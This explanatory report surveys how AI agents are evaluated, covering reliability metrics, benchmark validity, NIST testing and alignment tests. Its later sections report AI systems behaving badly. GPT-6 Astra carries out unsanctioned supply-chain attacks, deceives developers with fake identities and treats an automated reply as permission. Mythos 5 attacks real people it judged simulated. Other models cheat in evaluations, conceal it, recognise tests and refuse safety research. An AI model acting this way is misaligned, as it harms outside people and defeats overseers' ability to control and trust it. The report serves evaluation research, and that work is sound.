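Even if everyone agreed on the right answers, a model's average accuracy would not show how reliably it gives them. Suppose Model A always fails the same tenth of the tasks in a test and always completes the rest, while Model B fails each task one time in ten, at random. If testers run each task once, both models score about 90%.

The difference appears when testers run each task eight times. On any given task, Model A either always succeeds or always fails. Model B has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding all eight times on every task.

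| Measure, averaged over all tasks | Model A (fixed failures) | Model B (random failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | 90% | almost 100% |
| Eight successes in eight attempts | 90% | 43% |
| Majority of three attempts right | 90% | 97% |

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@8 is the relevant measure for a programmer who asks for eight versions of a function and keeps one that works, but an office that has to handle eight identical claims correctly needs pass^8. A developer who quotes only pass@8 will make Model B look nearly perfect to both.

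Researchers at Princeton University argue in their comment on NIST's draft that fixed failures are easier to manage, because a buyer can find the tasks that a model fails and deal with them separately. That is true if staff can recognise those tasks in advance. Random failures have a different advantage when a model only gives answers, because the buyer can ask three times and take the majority answer. Voting does not help with Model A, whose failures are fixed, and it cannot reverse a payment that either model has already sent.

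### Twelve measures of an agent

The Princeton researchers who wrote to NIST measured these differences in AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). When they wrote, they had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version of their paper covers 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted each task five times. There were 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web searches and files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

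The twelve measures fall into four groups:

- Consistency has four measures: whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, involve the same kinds of action, follow the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness has three, which show how much accuracy an agent keeps when its tools fail, when data arrive in a different format, and when the user words the request differently.
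- Predictability also has three. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, discrimination is how well its confidence separates successes from failures, and the Brier score combines the two.
- Safety has two: how often the agent breaks a rule, for instance by refunding too much, and how serious the breaches are.

The researchers measure consistency by taking the share of successful runs on each task, p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Model A would score 1 and Model B 0.64. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, until four readers pointed out the mistake. The corrected version still tends to score agents too high when there are only five runs, because a few runs can agree by luck. Model B would average about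 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

An agent can be consistent and still perform poorly. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency of results, while an agent with 66.5% accuracy scores 0.69. The weaker agent is consistent mainly because it keeps failing the same tasks.

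### How far reliability rose with accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87:

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
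|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The two scales are not directly comparable, since even the weakest agent had a robustness score of 0.92 and so had little room to improve. But the overall figures may also make the newer agents look more reliable than they are. About three quarters of the gap between the least accurate agent and the most reliable one comes from predictability, which the researchers measure with the Brier score. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a Brier score equal to its accuracy. It would therefore seem much more predictable as its accuracy rose from 17% to 80%, even if it had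 learned nothing about when it was likely to fail.

Discrimination shows this weakness more directly. When a task that the most accurate agent completed was paired with one it failed, the agent was more confident about the completed task only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An office that checked only this agent's low-confidence work would miss many of its errors, even though the agent's calibration score is a respectable 0.80. A model that claims 80% confidence on every task and completes 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but staff could not use its confidence to decide which tasks to check.

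Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures and changes of format. They varied more when the researchers reworded requests as real users might, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a customer-service agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a research question on GAIA may start a completely different web search. Their measure may understate the problem because it compares average accuracy before and after the rewording. If the rewording caused an agent to fail ten tasks it had passed before but succeed at ten others it had failed, the agent would still get a perfect score on this measure.

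These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could to limit random variation, so some models may be less consistent in ordinary use. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from websites that had copied the benchmark. They blocked both routes for the final version.

Their comment asks NIST to make reliability a goal of testing alongside capability, and to recommend benchmarks that testers can run repeatedly under varied conditions. It also asks for guidance on analysing each task's results across runs and reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average. Evaluators would publish transcripts so that others could check how an agent reached its result, and NIST would warn readers not to treat higher accuracy as proof of higher reliability. NIST's draft already mentions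 repeated trials, but mainly as a way to balance cost against uncertainty in the score.

### Failures too rare to see in a test

Five runs of a task can expose frequent failures but will usually miss rare ones. If a model fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If it does pass them all, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for large n.

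| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A model that passes 1,000 trials without a mistake could still fail 3,000 times a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need 3 million trials if none failed, or about 4.7 million if one did.

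The trials also have to resemble real use and differ from one another. Running 1,000 questions 3,000 times each gives 3 million results, but it can't reveal a failure that only some other question would trigger. Marking errors can also outnumber real failures. If a model fails once in a million trials and the automatic marker wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000, then 3 million trials will produce about three real failures and 3,000 false alarms, and someone has to read them all to find the real ones.

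Engineers in older industries face the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Regulators therefore also examine how a system works. The aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to run the same way every time, and the nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail. Developers have no comparable method for analysing a large language model.

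Red teaming can find rare failures with far fewer trials. It doesn't show how often those failures will happen, because attackers choose their requests to cause them.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

A failure rate does not show whether the same failure is repeated across many offices. If 1,000 benefits offices each employ a different clerk who gets 1% of cases wrong, the clerks will mostly make different mistakes, and a colleague will notice some of them. If all the offices use one model that misreads a rule affecting 1% of cases, the error rate is still 1%, but every claimant covered by that rule gets the wrong decision, whichever office they go to.

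Shared failures also make checking less useful. Two independent checkers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1%, whereas two copies of Model A will miss the same 10%. Using a different company's model as the checker may help, although models trained on similar text may share some mistakes. A national test could make the problem worse if it led every agency to buy the model with the highest score. Even if that model made fewer mistakes than any rival, no agency would be using a different model that could reveal them.

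### Whether the test measures the right quality

A model can be perfectly consistent on a test that measures the wrong thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading research conferences to see how their designers had dealt with this problem of construct validity.

About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of the quality they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half offered evidence of construct validity.

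The review uses AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of how a sound exam can be a poor benchmark. Students take AIME without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score would not predict how well it does the same kind of mathematics with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

A test can also accidentally measure a second ability, such as following a format. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format. Suppose one model answers 90% of the questions correctly but follows the format only 80% of the time, while another answers 80% correctly and always follows the format. If correctness and formatting are independent, the first model scores 72% and the second scores 80%, even though the first answers more questions correctly. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills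 separately, or letting models retry when only the format is wrong.

The review's percentages are approximate because experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The percentages also describe what the papers reported, so a benchmark could be better than its paper suggests. The review covers papers up to 2024, and most of the government tests came later.

### Tests for the work of government

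A government that wants to buy AI agents may not find a suitable benchmark among those already published. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) searched more than 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all their criteria: it had to use realistic tasks from public-sector work, link them into a process, and report both cost and fairness between groups.

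Linked tasks matter because errors accumulate. If a benefits claim needs ten steps and an agent gets each right 95% of the time, it handles the whole claim correctly only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A benchmark that tested only the final decision would miss mistakes in collecting documents or telling the claimant the result. Rystrøm and colleagues cite research on earlier failures of automated government, including the Dutch benefits scandal. That research found that officials had focused too much on the decision and too little on the steps before and after it.

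Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness. The researchers used a language model to classify the papers and checked its labels against their own on a sample of 54. The two sets of labels agreed poorly on whether a benchmark tested a linked process, and the model labelled fewer benchmarks as relevant to the public sector, so it may have missed some. But the labels agreed well on cost and fairness, and those two criteria alone rule out all but one of the papers.

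A general benchmark can still be informative, because some demands of public work also apply elsewhere. An agent that cannot fill in a form correctly for a company will not manage it for a ministry. Success at a company is weaker evidence of success at a ministry, because the company may not have to treat every applicant equally or give reasons that a court can review.

### From a model to a product

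A change in the mix of requests can lower a model's success rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of clear requests and 70% of vague ones. On a test in which 90% of the requests are clear, it scores 92.5%. In an office where only 40% are clear, it succeeds 80% of the time.

The product usually differs from the tested model in other ways too. The company that builds it writes its own instructions, connects it to its own databases and decides which actions need a person's approval. Each choice can introduce failures or prevent them. For example, a payment system may reject a model's wrong refund amounts before they do any harm. But if the product lets the model delete a database, even an accurate model may do great harm with one mistaken command. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions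 not to. They say their measures could have revealed the risk beforehand, but they made that judgement afterwards and did not test the assistant.

NIST tried to test products, and the people using them, in its ARIA pilot. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three everyday tasks (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The first task was to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. The second was to plan meals around a user's diet, which stood in for the risks of personalised advice. The third was to help plan a trip without confidently stating false information.

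NIST tested the applications in three ways. For the travel task, it sent five fixed prompts about a trip from Gaithersburg to Baltimore. Red teamers tried to make the application invent places or suggest impossible routes, such as driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned trips of their own choice and filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators assessed a total of 508 conversations across the three tasks.

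NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published these examples:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. But the results for a single application depended heavily on the kind of test. The travel planner looked almost free of problems on the fixed prompts but worse when people used it. The meal planner did far worse on the fixed prompts than when people used it, perhaps because several of the prompts made difficult requests, such as hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease. The fixed-prompt scores come only from annotators, while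 the others also include users' opinions, but the pattern remains when those opinions are left out.

Users and annotators often disagreed. In field testing, users gave the television application a risk score of 5.00 and annotators gave it 3.58. Users gave the meal planner 2.03 and annotators gave it 3.56. A user may enjoy a recipe without noticing the diet-breaking ingredient that an annotator is looking for. Annotators were also sometimes unsure. When they first judged whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times.

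The pilot shows that a public body can test a finished product with real people. It provides weaker evidence about the applications themselves, because some scores depend on as few as three fixed prompts, and NIST is still working out how to measure the scores' uncertainty. NIST did not track the applications in ordinary use, so nobody knows whether a worse score predicted more harm. ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

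### What a standard could require

A standard could require testers to run each task several times and report both average accuracy and the share of tasks the model completed every time. Reporting consistency alone would be a mistake, since a model that fails every task on every run is perfectly consistent. The number of runs should depend on how the model will be used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but is unacceptable if it acts alone.

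Testers could also reword each request, including with mistakes that real users make, and report how many tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse. With 1,000 tasks, the original wording plus five others, and five runs of each, a tester would have to mark 30,000 answers. Doing the same for a random sample of 100 tasks would reduce that to 3,000, but the result would be less precise. The new wordings should stay secret until after the test.

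Reports should separate failures by type and severity. An agent that makes 100 formatting errors has the same failure rate as one that makes 99 and deletes a customer's records. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers could count these violations because they had complete transcripts. A standard could require developers to show transcripts to an auditor if privacy prevented publication.

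After buying a product, an agency could check a random sample of its work. If 300 independent cases contain no error, the error rate is probably below 1%. The agency should repeat the check when the supplier changes the model, the instructions or the connected tools, because the earlier cases came from a different product. Real use also produces far more cases than any test. A service that handles 3 million requests a month will have a one-in-a-million failure about three times a month, but its owner will learn of it only if someone notices and reports it.

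The agencies and their suppliers hold the records, so NIST could not do this monitoring from a central laboratory. It could set a standard method for them to follow, covering what to record, how to draw the sample and which failures to report to each other. An agency that found its model had misread a rule could then warn every other office using the same model.

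## What a score can show about alignment

A model could pass every test of reliability and still work against its users, as long as it did so consistently. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is testing it. Companies and governments apply the term to tests of three different things, and a pass means something different in each.

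### Rules, abilities and dispositions

| What the test measures | Example | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with content rules | Does the model refuse to explain how to make a bomb? | The model, or a filter around it, followed the rule on these requests |
| Dangerous ability | Can the model break into a well-defended network? | It could not do so with the tools, time and money it had |
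| Disposition to act against instructions | Does the model leave alone the computers that testers put off limits? | It obeyed in the situations that the testers set up |

Content rules are the easiest of these to test and train for, and most of China's pass mark depends on them. But a model that refuses to discuss explosives may still, when working as an agent, delete files its user told it to keep.

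An ability test measures what a model can do when asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in, and told models to take control of part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These results are alarming, but they are not evidence of misalignment, because the testers told the models to break in.

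Sol's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human helper might have got it further. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI treats its results as the minimum a model can do. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to get through it.

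Disposition tests come closest to measuring alignment. Testers give an agent a job and a rule, then see whether it breaks the rule when it has the opportunity. A model that does may still cause little harm if it lacks the ability or if safeguards outside the model stop it. But even a perfectly obedient model with strong hacking skills is dangerous if a criminal uses it. A government therefore needs separate results for disposition, ability and safeguards. If it averaged them into one alignment score, a model that became better at refusing requests and more inclined to exceed its instructions could keep the same score.

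### What the best-known benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks in the EU's code of practice, which lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that developers should consider. A language model labelled each question, and its labels agreed well with those of experts on a sample of 597. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own. Five tested autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 concerned cyberattacks.

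*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) overstates this finding as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". Prandi and colleagues studied only six benchmarks, which they chose largely because developers often report them, and they point out that other safety tests exist. AISI had already published RepliBench, a test of whether models can replicate themselves, in spring 2025. In March 2026, it added SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the closed environment they run in.

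The six chosen tests also leave out relevant ones that developers do report. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks, which give some evidence of a model's ability to do AI research. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although their table shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use them.

The total is inflated too. One benchmark, MMLU, supplies 115,700 of the questions, but its test has only about 14,000. Nearly all the rest are practice questions that its makers took from other datasets for training. More than half of the questions in the analysis therefore don't count towards any model's score.

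Prandi and colleagues linked 844 questions in the six benchmarks to loss of control, and 813 of those came under "misalignment". Most of the 813 were exam questions about ethical theories, and a model can correctly describe Kant's view of lying and still lie. More questions of this type would not help, because a multiple-choice answer cannot show whether an agent would hide its actions from a supervisor. A regulator can safely conclude that scores on familiar benchmarks such as MMLU are no evidence of control, but cannot conclude that no relevant test exists.

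### Safety scores that follow general ability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, as Ren, Basart and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave dozens of models ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to a single capability score. They also ranked the models on safety benchmarks and calculated how closely each ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation near 1 means that the safety benchmark puts the models in almost the same order as the capability score.

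Scores on several well-known tests closely followed models' capability. These tests included TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements. Scores on tests of social bias, sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks followed capability much less. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

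A developer could therefore train a bigger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Users would still benefit from a more truthful model, but a government that rewarded the score would be rewarding developers for something they were already doing. The correlations also describe the models of the time. If developers start training for a particular safety test, its scores can stop correlating with general ability, and the old correlation no longer shows what the test measures.

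*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) has since found the same confusion in another form among small models. It tested 26 open models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five widely used benchmark suites. On four of the suites, automated judges scored answers as harmful (0 points), ambiguous (0.5) or safe (1). Ambiguous verdicts dominated. Small models often failed to follow complicated requests and gave irrelevant or meaningless answers, which were neither harmful nor refusals.

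Suppose one model refuses half of dangerous requests and obeys the rest, while another answers everything with gibberish. If each ambiguous answer scores 0.5, both models average 0.5. The second model's score rises to 1 if the tester counts ambiguous answers as safe, and falls to 0 if the tester counts them as harmful. Shaik and colleagues found that reasonable scoring choices like these changed the rankings substantially, even though the models' answers stayed the same. In one suite, the two smallest versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, looked safer than the larger ones.

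The fifth suite, BBQ, tests social bias with multiple-choice questions. One small model scored close to zero because it often wrote "Okay" instead of choosing A, B or C.

The problem is smaller for leading models, which produce much less gibberish, but it matters for a national standard that would also cover the small models that run on phones. Such a standard should report the rates of harmful, safe and unusable answers separately. Tests of agents need a similar check on whether the agent did anything. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks.

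### When a model recognises the test

Even a test that measures the right quality predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves in much the same way during the test. The model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars could during emissions tests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model breaks an important rule in 20% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, it will break the rule in 2.9% of them (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%). If it misclassifies 5% of real situations as tests, it will break the rule in about 19% of real situations. Adding more test items of the same kind would make the estimate of the 2.9% more precise but wouldn't help the tester estimate the 19%.

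Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness from models' written reasoning. In an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, the share of cases in which the model wrote about possibly being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Anthropic reported a rate of about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its automated audits that year. These figures come from different tests, so they are not comparable. They also exclude any awareness that a model does not write down, and they do not show how many models changed their behaviour as a result.

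A test environment can contain many clues about who is running the test. In April 2026, AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Bengio and colleagues warn that evaluation awareness could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release. It is less clear how much models understand about their situation in general. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They judged "situational awareness", a broader quality that includes a model's knowledge of itself, to be weakly implausible because the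 best-designed study found evidence against it. But they call it the property most sensitive to how they scored the studies, and more generous scoring could reverse their judgement. Memorisation could explain why a model recites facts about itself, but it less easily explains how a model identifies its tester from files in the test environment.

### GPT-6 Astra outside its instructions

In September 2026, AISI produced one of the clearest findings of misaligned behaviour. It gave models simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded whether they attacked anything outside the challenge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on.

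Astra created false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. Before an attack, it often asked for permission. An automatic reply told it to decide for itself, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a person. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets on the internet.

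The exact rates depend on the set-up. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and GPT-5.5 had fewer runs than the other models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's report, adds that some models ran out of budget partway through an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

OpenAI's own testing ranked the models in the opposite order from AISI's. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI's training may have taught Astra to respect boundaries in the kind of task OpenAI tested, but not in AISI's scenarios. A buyer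 who saw only the 0% result would not have known that such scenarios existed.

### Why a fault is stronger evidence than a clean result

AISI needed only one well-documented run to show that Astra could behave this way under some conditions, but no number of clean runs could rule the behaviour out, because the testers might have missed the conditions that trigger it.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious fault of this kind. The table shows how likely the official should consider the fault after one test, depending on how good the test is.

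| Faulty models the test exposes | Sound models it wrongly accuses | Chance of a fault after a bad result | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 98% | 29% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Evaluation awareness can make a test like the one in the top row work like the one in the middle row. A bad result is still strong evidence of a fault, but a clean result barely changes the official's opinion.

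The bottom row shows that a bad result is also uninformative if sound models misbehave in tests as often as faulty ones do. This could happen if a model treated the exercise as a game and attacked targets it would have left alone in reality. For this reason, AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results.

That defence is less comforting after an accident at AISI in July 2026, when agents in a routine cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI described the behaviour as sustained and new. The worst of it came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which attempted a supply-chain attack on real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's later analysis, found that the model's reasoning had called these people "personas" and treated them as simulated. Mythos 5 may have attacked only because it thought nobody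 was real, but a model that behaves badly whenever it suspects a simulation is dangerous if that suspicion is sometimes wrong.

A test that finds no misbehaviour can still be useful if the testers searched well. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. Refusals may be a problem in themselves, and they also reduce the evidence, because a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it. If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks, the testers can look for sabotage in only the other 60.

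Uuk and colleagues make a similar distinction about the wider evidence. They call loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that studies point towards it but have serious weaknesses, not that it is unlikely. Seven of their assessments concerned strategic deception, and several independent experiments had demonstrated it. Critics can reply that artificial prompts may have led the models to imitate deception. The review may also overrepresent striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

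### Making the test more like real use

The obvious fix is to remove the clues that a scenario is a test. Souly and colleagues built software that imitates the way a company uses a coding agent internally, and none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish the resulting records from records of real use. Testers should run this check routinely, because their own judgment that a scenario is realistic may be wrong. But however realistic the files are, the events in a scenario can still suggest to a model that it is being tested. When the researchers asked them directly, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 could distinguish tests from real use.

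Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. A test with real internet access contains fewer clues that it is a test, but it lets a misbehaving agent reach real people, as happened at AISI in July. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations' systems after someone left a test environment connected to the internet. Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies had high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. They doubt that responsible researchers can ever achieve it for the most dangerous behaviour, since it would be irresponsible to let a model copy itself across the internet as a test.

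Testers can also build tests from past accidents. After the July incident, AISI wrote 100 varied scenarios to measure whether a model would attack people unconnected with its task, and ran eight recent models through them. Future models can be given the same test, but developers will train against it, and it cannot reveal a kind of failure that no earlier model has shown. AISI calls the search for new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

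### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes find patterns in a model's internal calculations that appear when it recognises a test, then suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. The method does not rely on the model's self-reports, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which developers rarely give to outside testers. Researchers may also misidentify a pattern, and suppressing a pattern could damage another ability, causing mistakes that look like misconduct.

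Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, and the transcripts of Astra and Mythos 5 were informative, but a standard can't rely on it alone. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in cyber evaluations had tried to cheat, meaning it tried to take a forbidden or unintended shortcut. The models often did so without mentioning it in their reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked. OpenAI also concluded from its work on Astra that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

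### Checking against records of real use

Developers' records of what people ask their models to do are evidence that no laboratory can imitate well. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated how the new model would behave using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Tasks from real work contain fewer signs that a scenario is invented. They also come in realistic proportions, whereas testers who write scenarios tend to fill them with temptations to misbehave.

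If none of 54,000 independent tasks contained a particular failure, its rate on tasks like those would probably be below about 1 in 18,000. But OpenAI's engineers do different work from most of its customers, and may almost never give a model the kind of opportunity that AISI's scenarios did. OpenAI itself cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

Records of a model's behaviour after release can help check the pre-release tests. If a model broke a rule in 3% of trials before release and in 0.1% of comparable cases afterwards, the trials may have encouraged violations more than real use does, or the monitoring may be missing most of the failures. Reading a random sample of the cases the monitor passed would help distinguish these explanations. If the rate was higher in use than in the trials, evaluation awareness would be one of the first explanations to examine.

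An outside auditor could make this comparison without publishing users' conversations, though the developer would have to hand over complete records. Uuk and colleagues support monitoring after release but do not think it is enough. They warn that in the most serious cases, the failure might be impossible to detect, trace to a model or undo.

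## Using a score to limit training or release

An alignment test that finds no problems is weak evidence that a model is aligned, but a government that controls releases still has to decide whether to allow each one. It can make that decision mechanically by setting a pass mark. Suppose a developer may release a model only if at least 90% of its answers to a set of test questions are acceptable. A developer whose model scores 91% then has no legal reason to improve it further. A model that scores 89% is blocked while one that scores 91% can be released, although chance can easily account for the difference.

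### How often a pass mark is wrong

A model's true rate is the share of acceptable answers it would give to all questions of the same kind. If the test questions are unrelated, a 90% mark works like this:

| True rate | Chance of passing with 300 questions | Chance of passing with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 16% | 3% |
| 90% | 55% | 53% |
| 92% | 91% | 99% |

On the shorter test, a model with a true rate of 88% wrongly passes about one time in six, and a model at 92% wrongly fails about one time in eleven. Holding both error rates to about 5% takes a little over 600 unrelated questions, or roughly three times as many if the questions come in groups of five closely related ones.

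A government that worries more about bad releases than needless delays can raise the pass mark. If it requires 274 acceptable answers out of 300, the 88% model's chance of passing falls from 16% to 4%, but the 92% model's chance of failing rises to 29%. The government can reduce both errors only by using a longer test.

Repeated attempts make a wrong pass much more likely. If the 88% model can retake the 300-question test with new questions each time, its chance of passing at least once is 30% after two attempts, 42% after three and 59% after five. With 1,000 questions, the chance after five attempts is about 13%.

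A regulator could instead combine the answers from every attempt. After three attempts at the shorter test, the 88% model would have answered 900 questions, and its chance of reaching 90% overall would be about 3%. The developer might object that the old answers no longer counted because it had since improved the model. The regulator could then ask what had changed and start again with a longer test.

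### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on training

A limit on training would apply earlier than a release test, which comes after the developer has built the model and perhaps started using it internally. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

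In a statement, OpenAI called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the model. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

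To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records, for each token, the probability that the model had assigned to it before seeing it. leon2k2k2k, in *Parameter Golf*, gives the example of "The president signed the ___", where a good model expects "bill" or "order" and would be surprised by "banana". If the tokens that actually appear had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

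perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as one choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

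OpenAI published its own series of scores with the proposal. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, which are the usual choice.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
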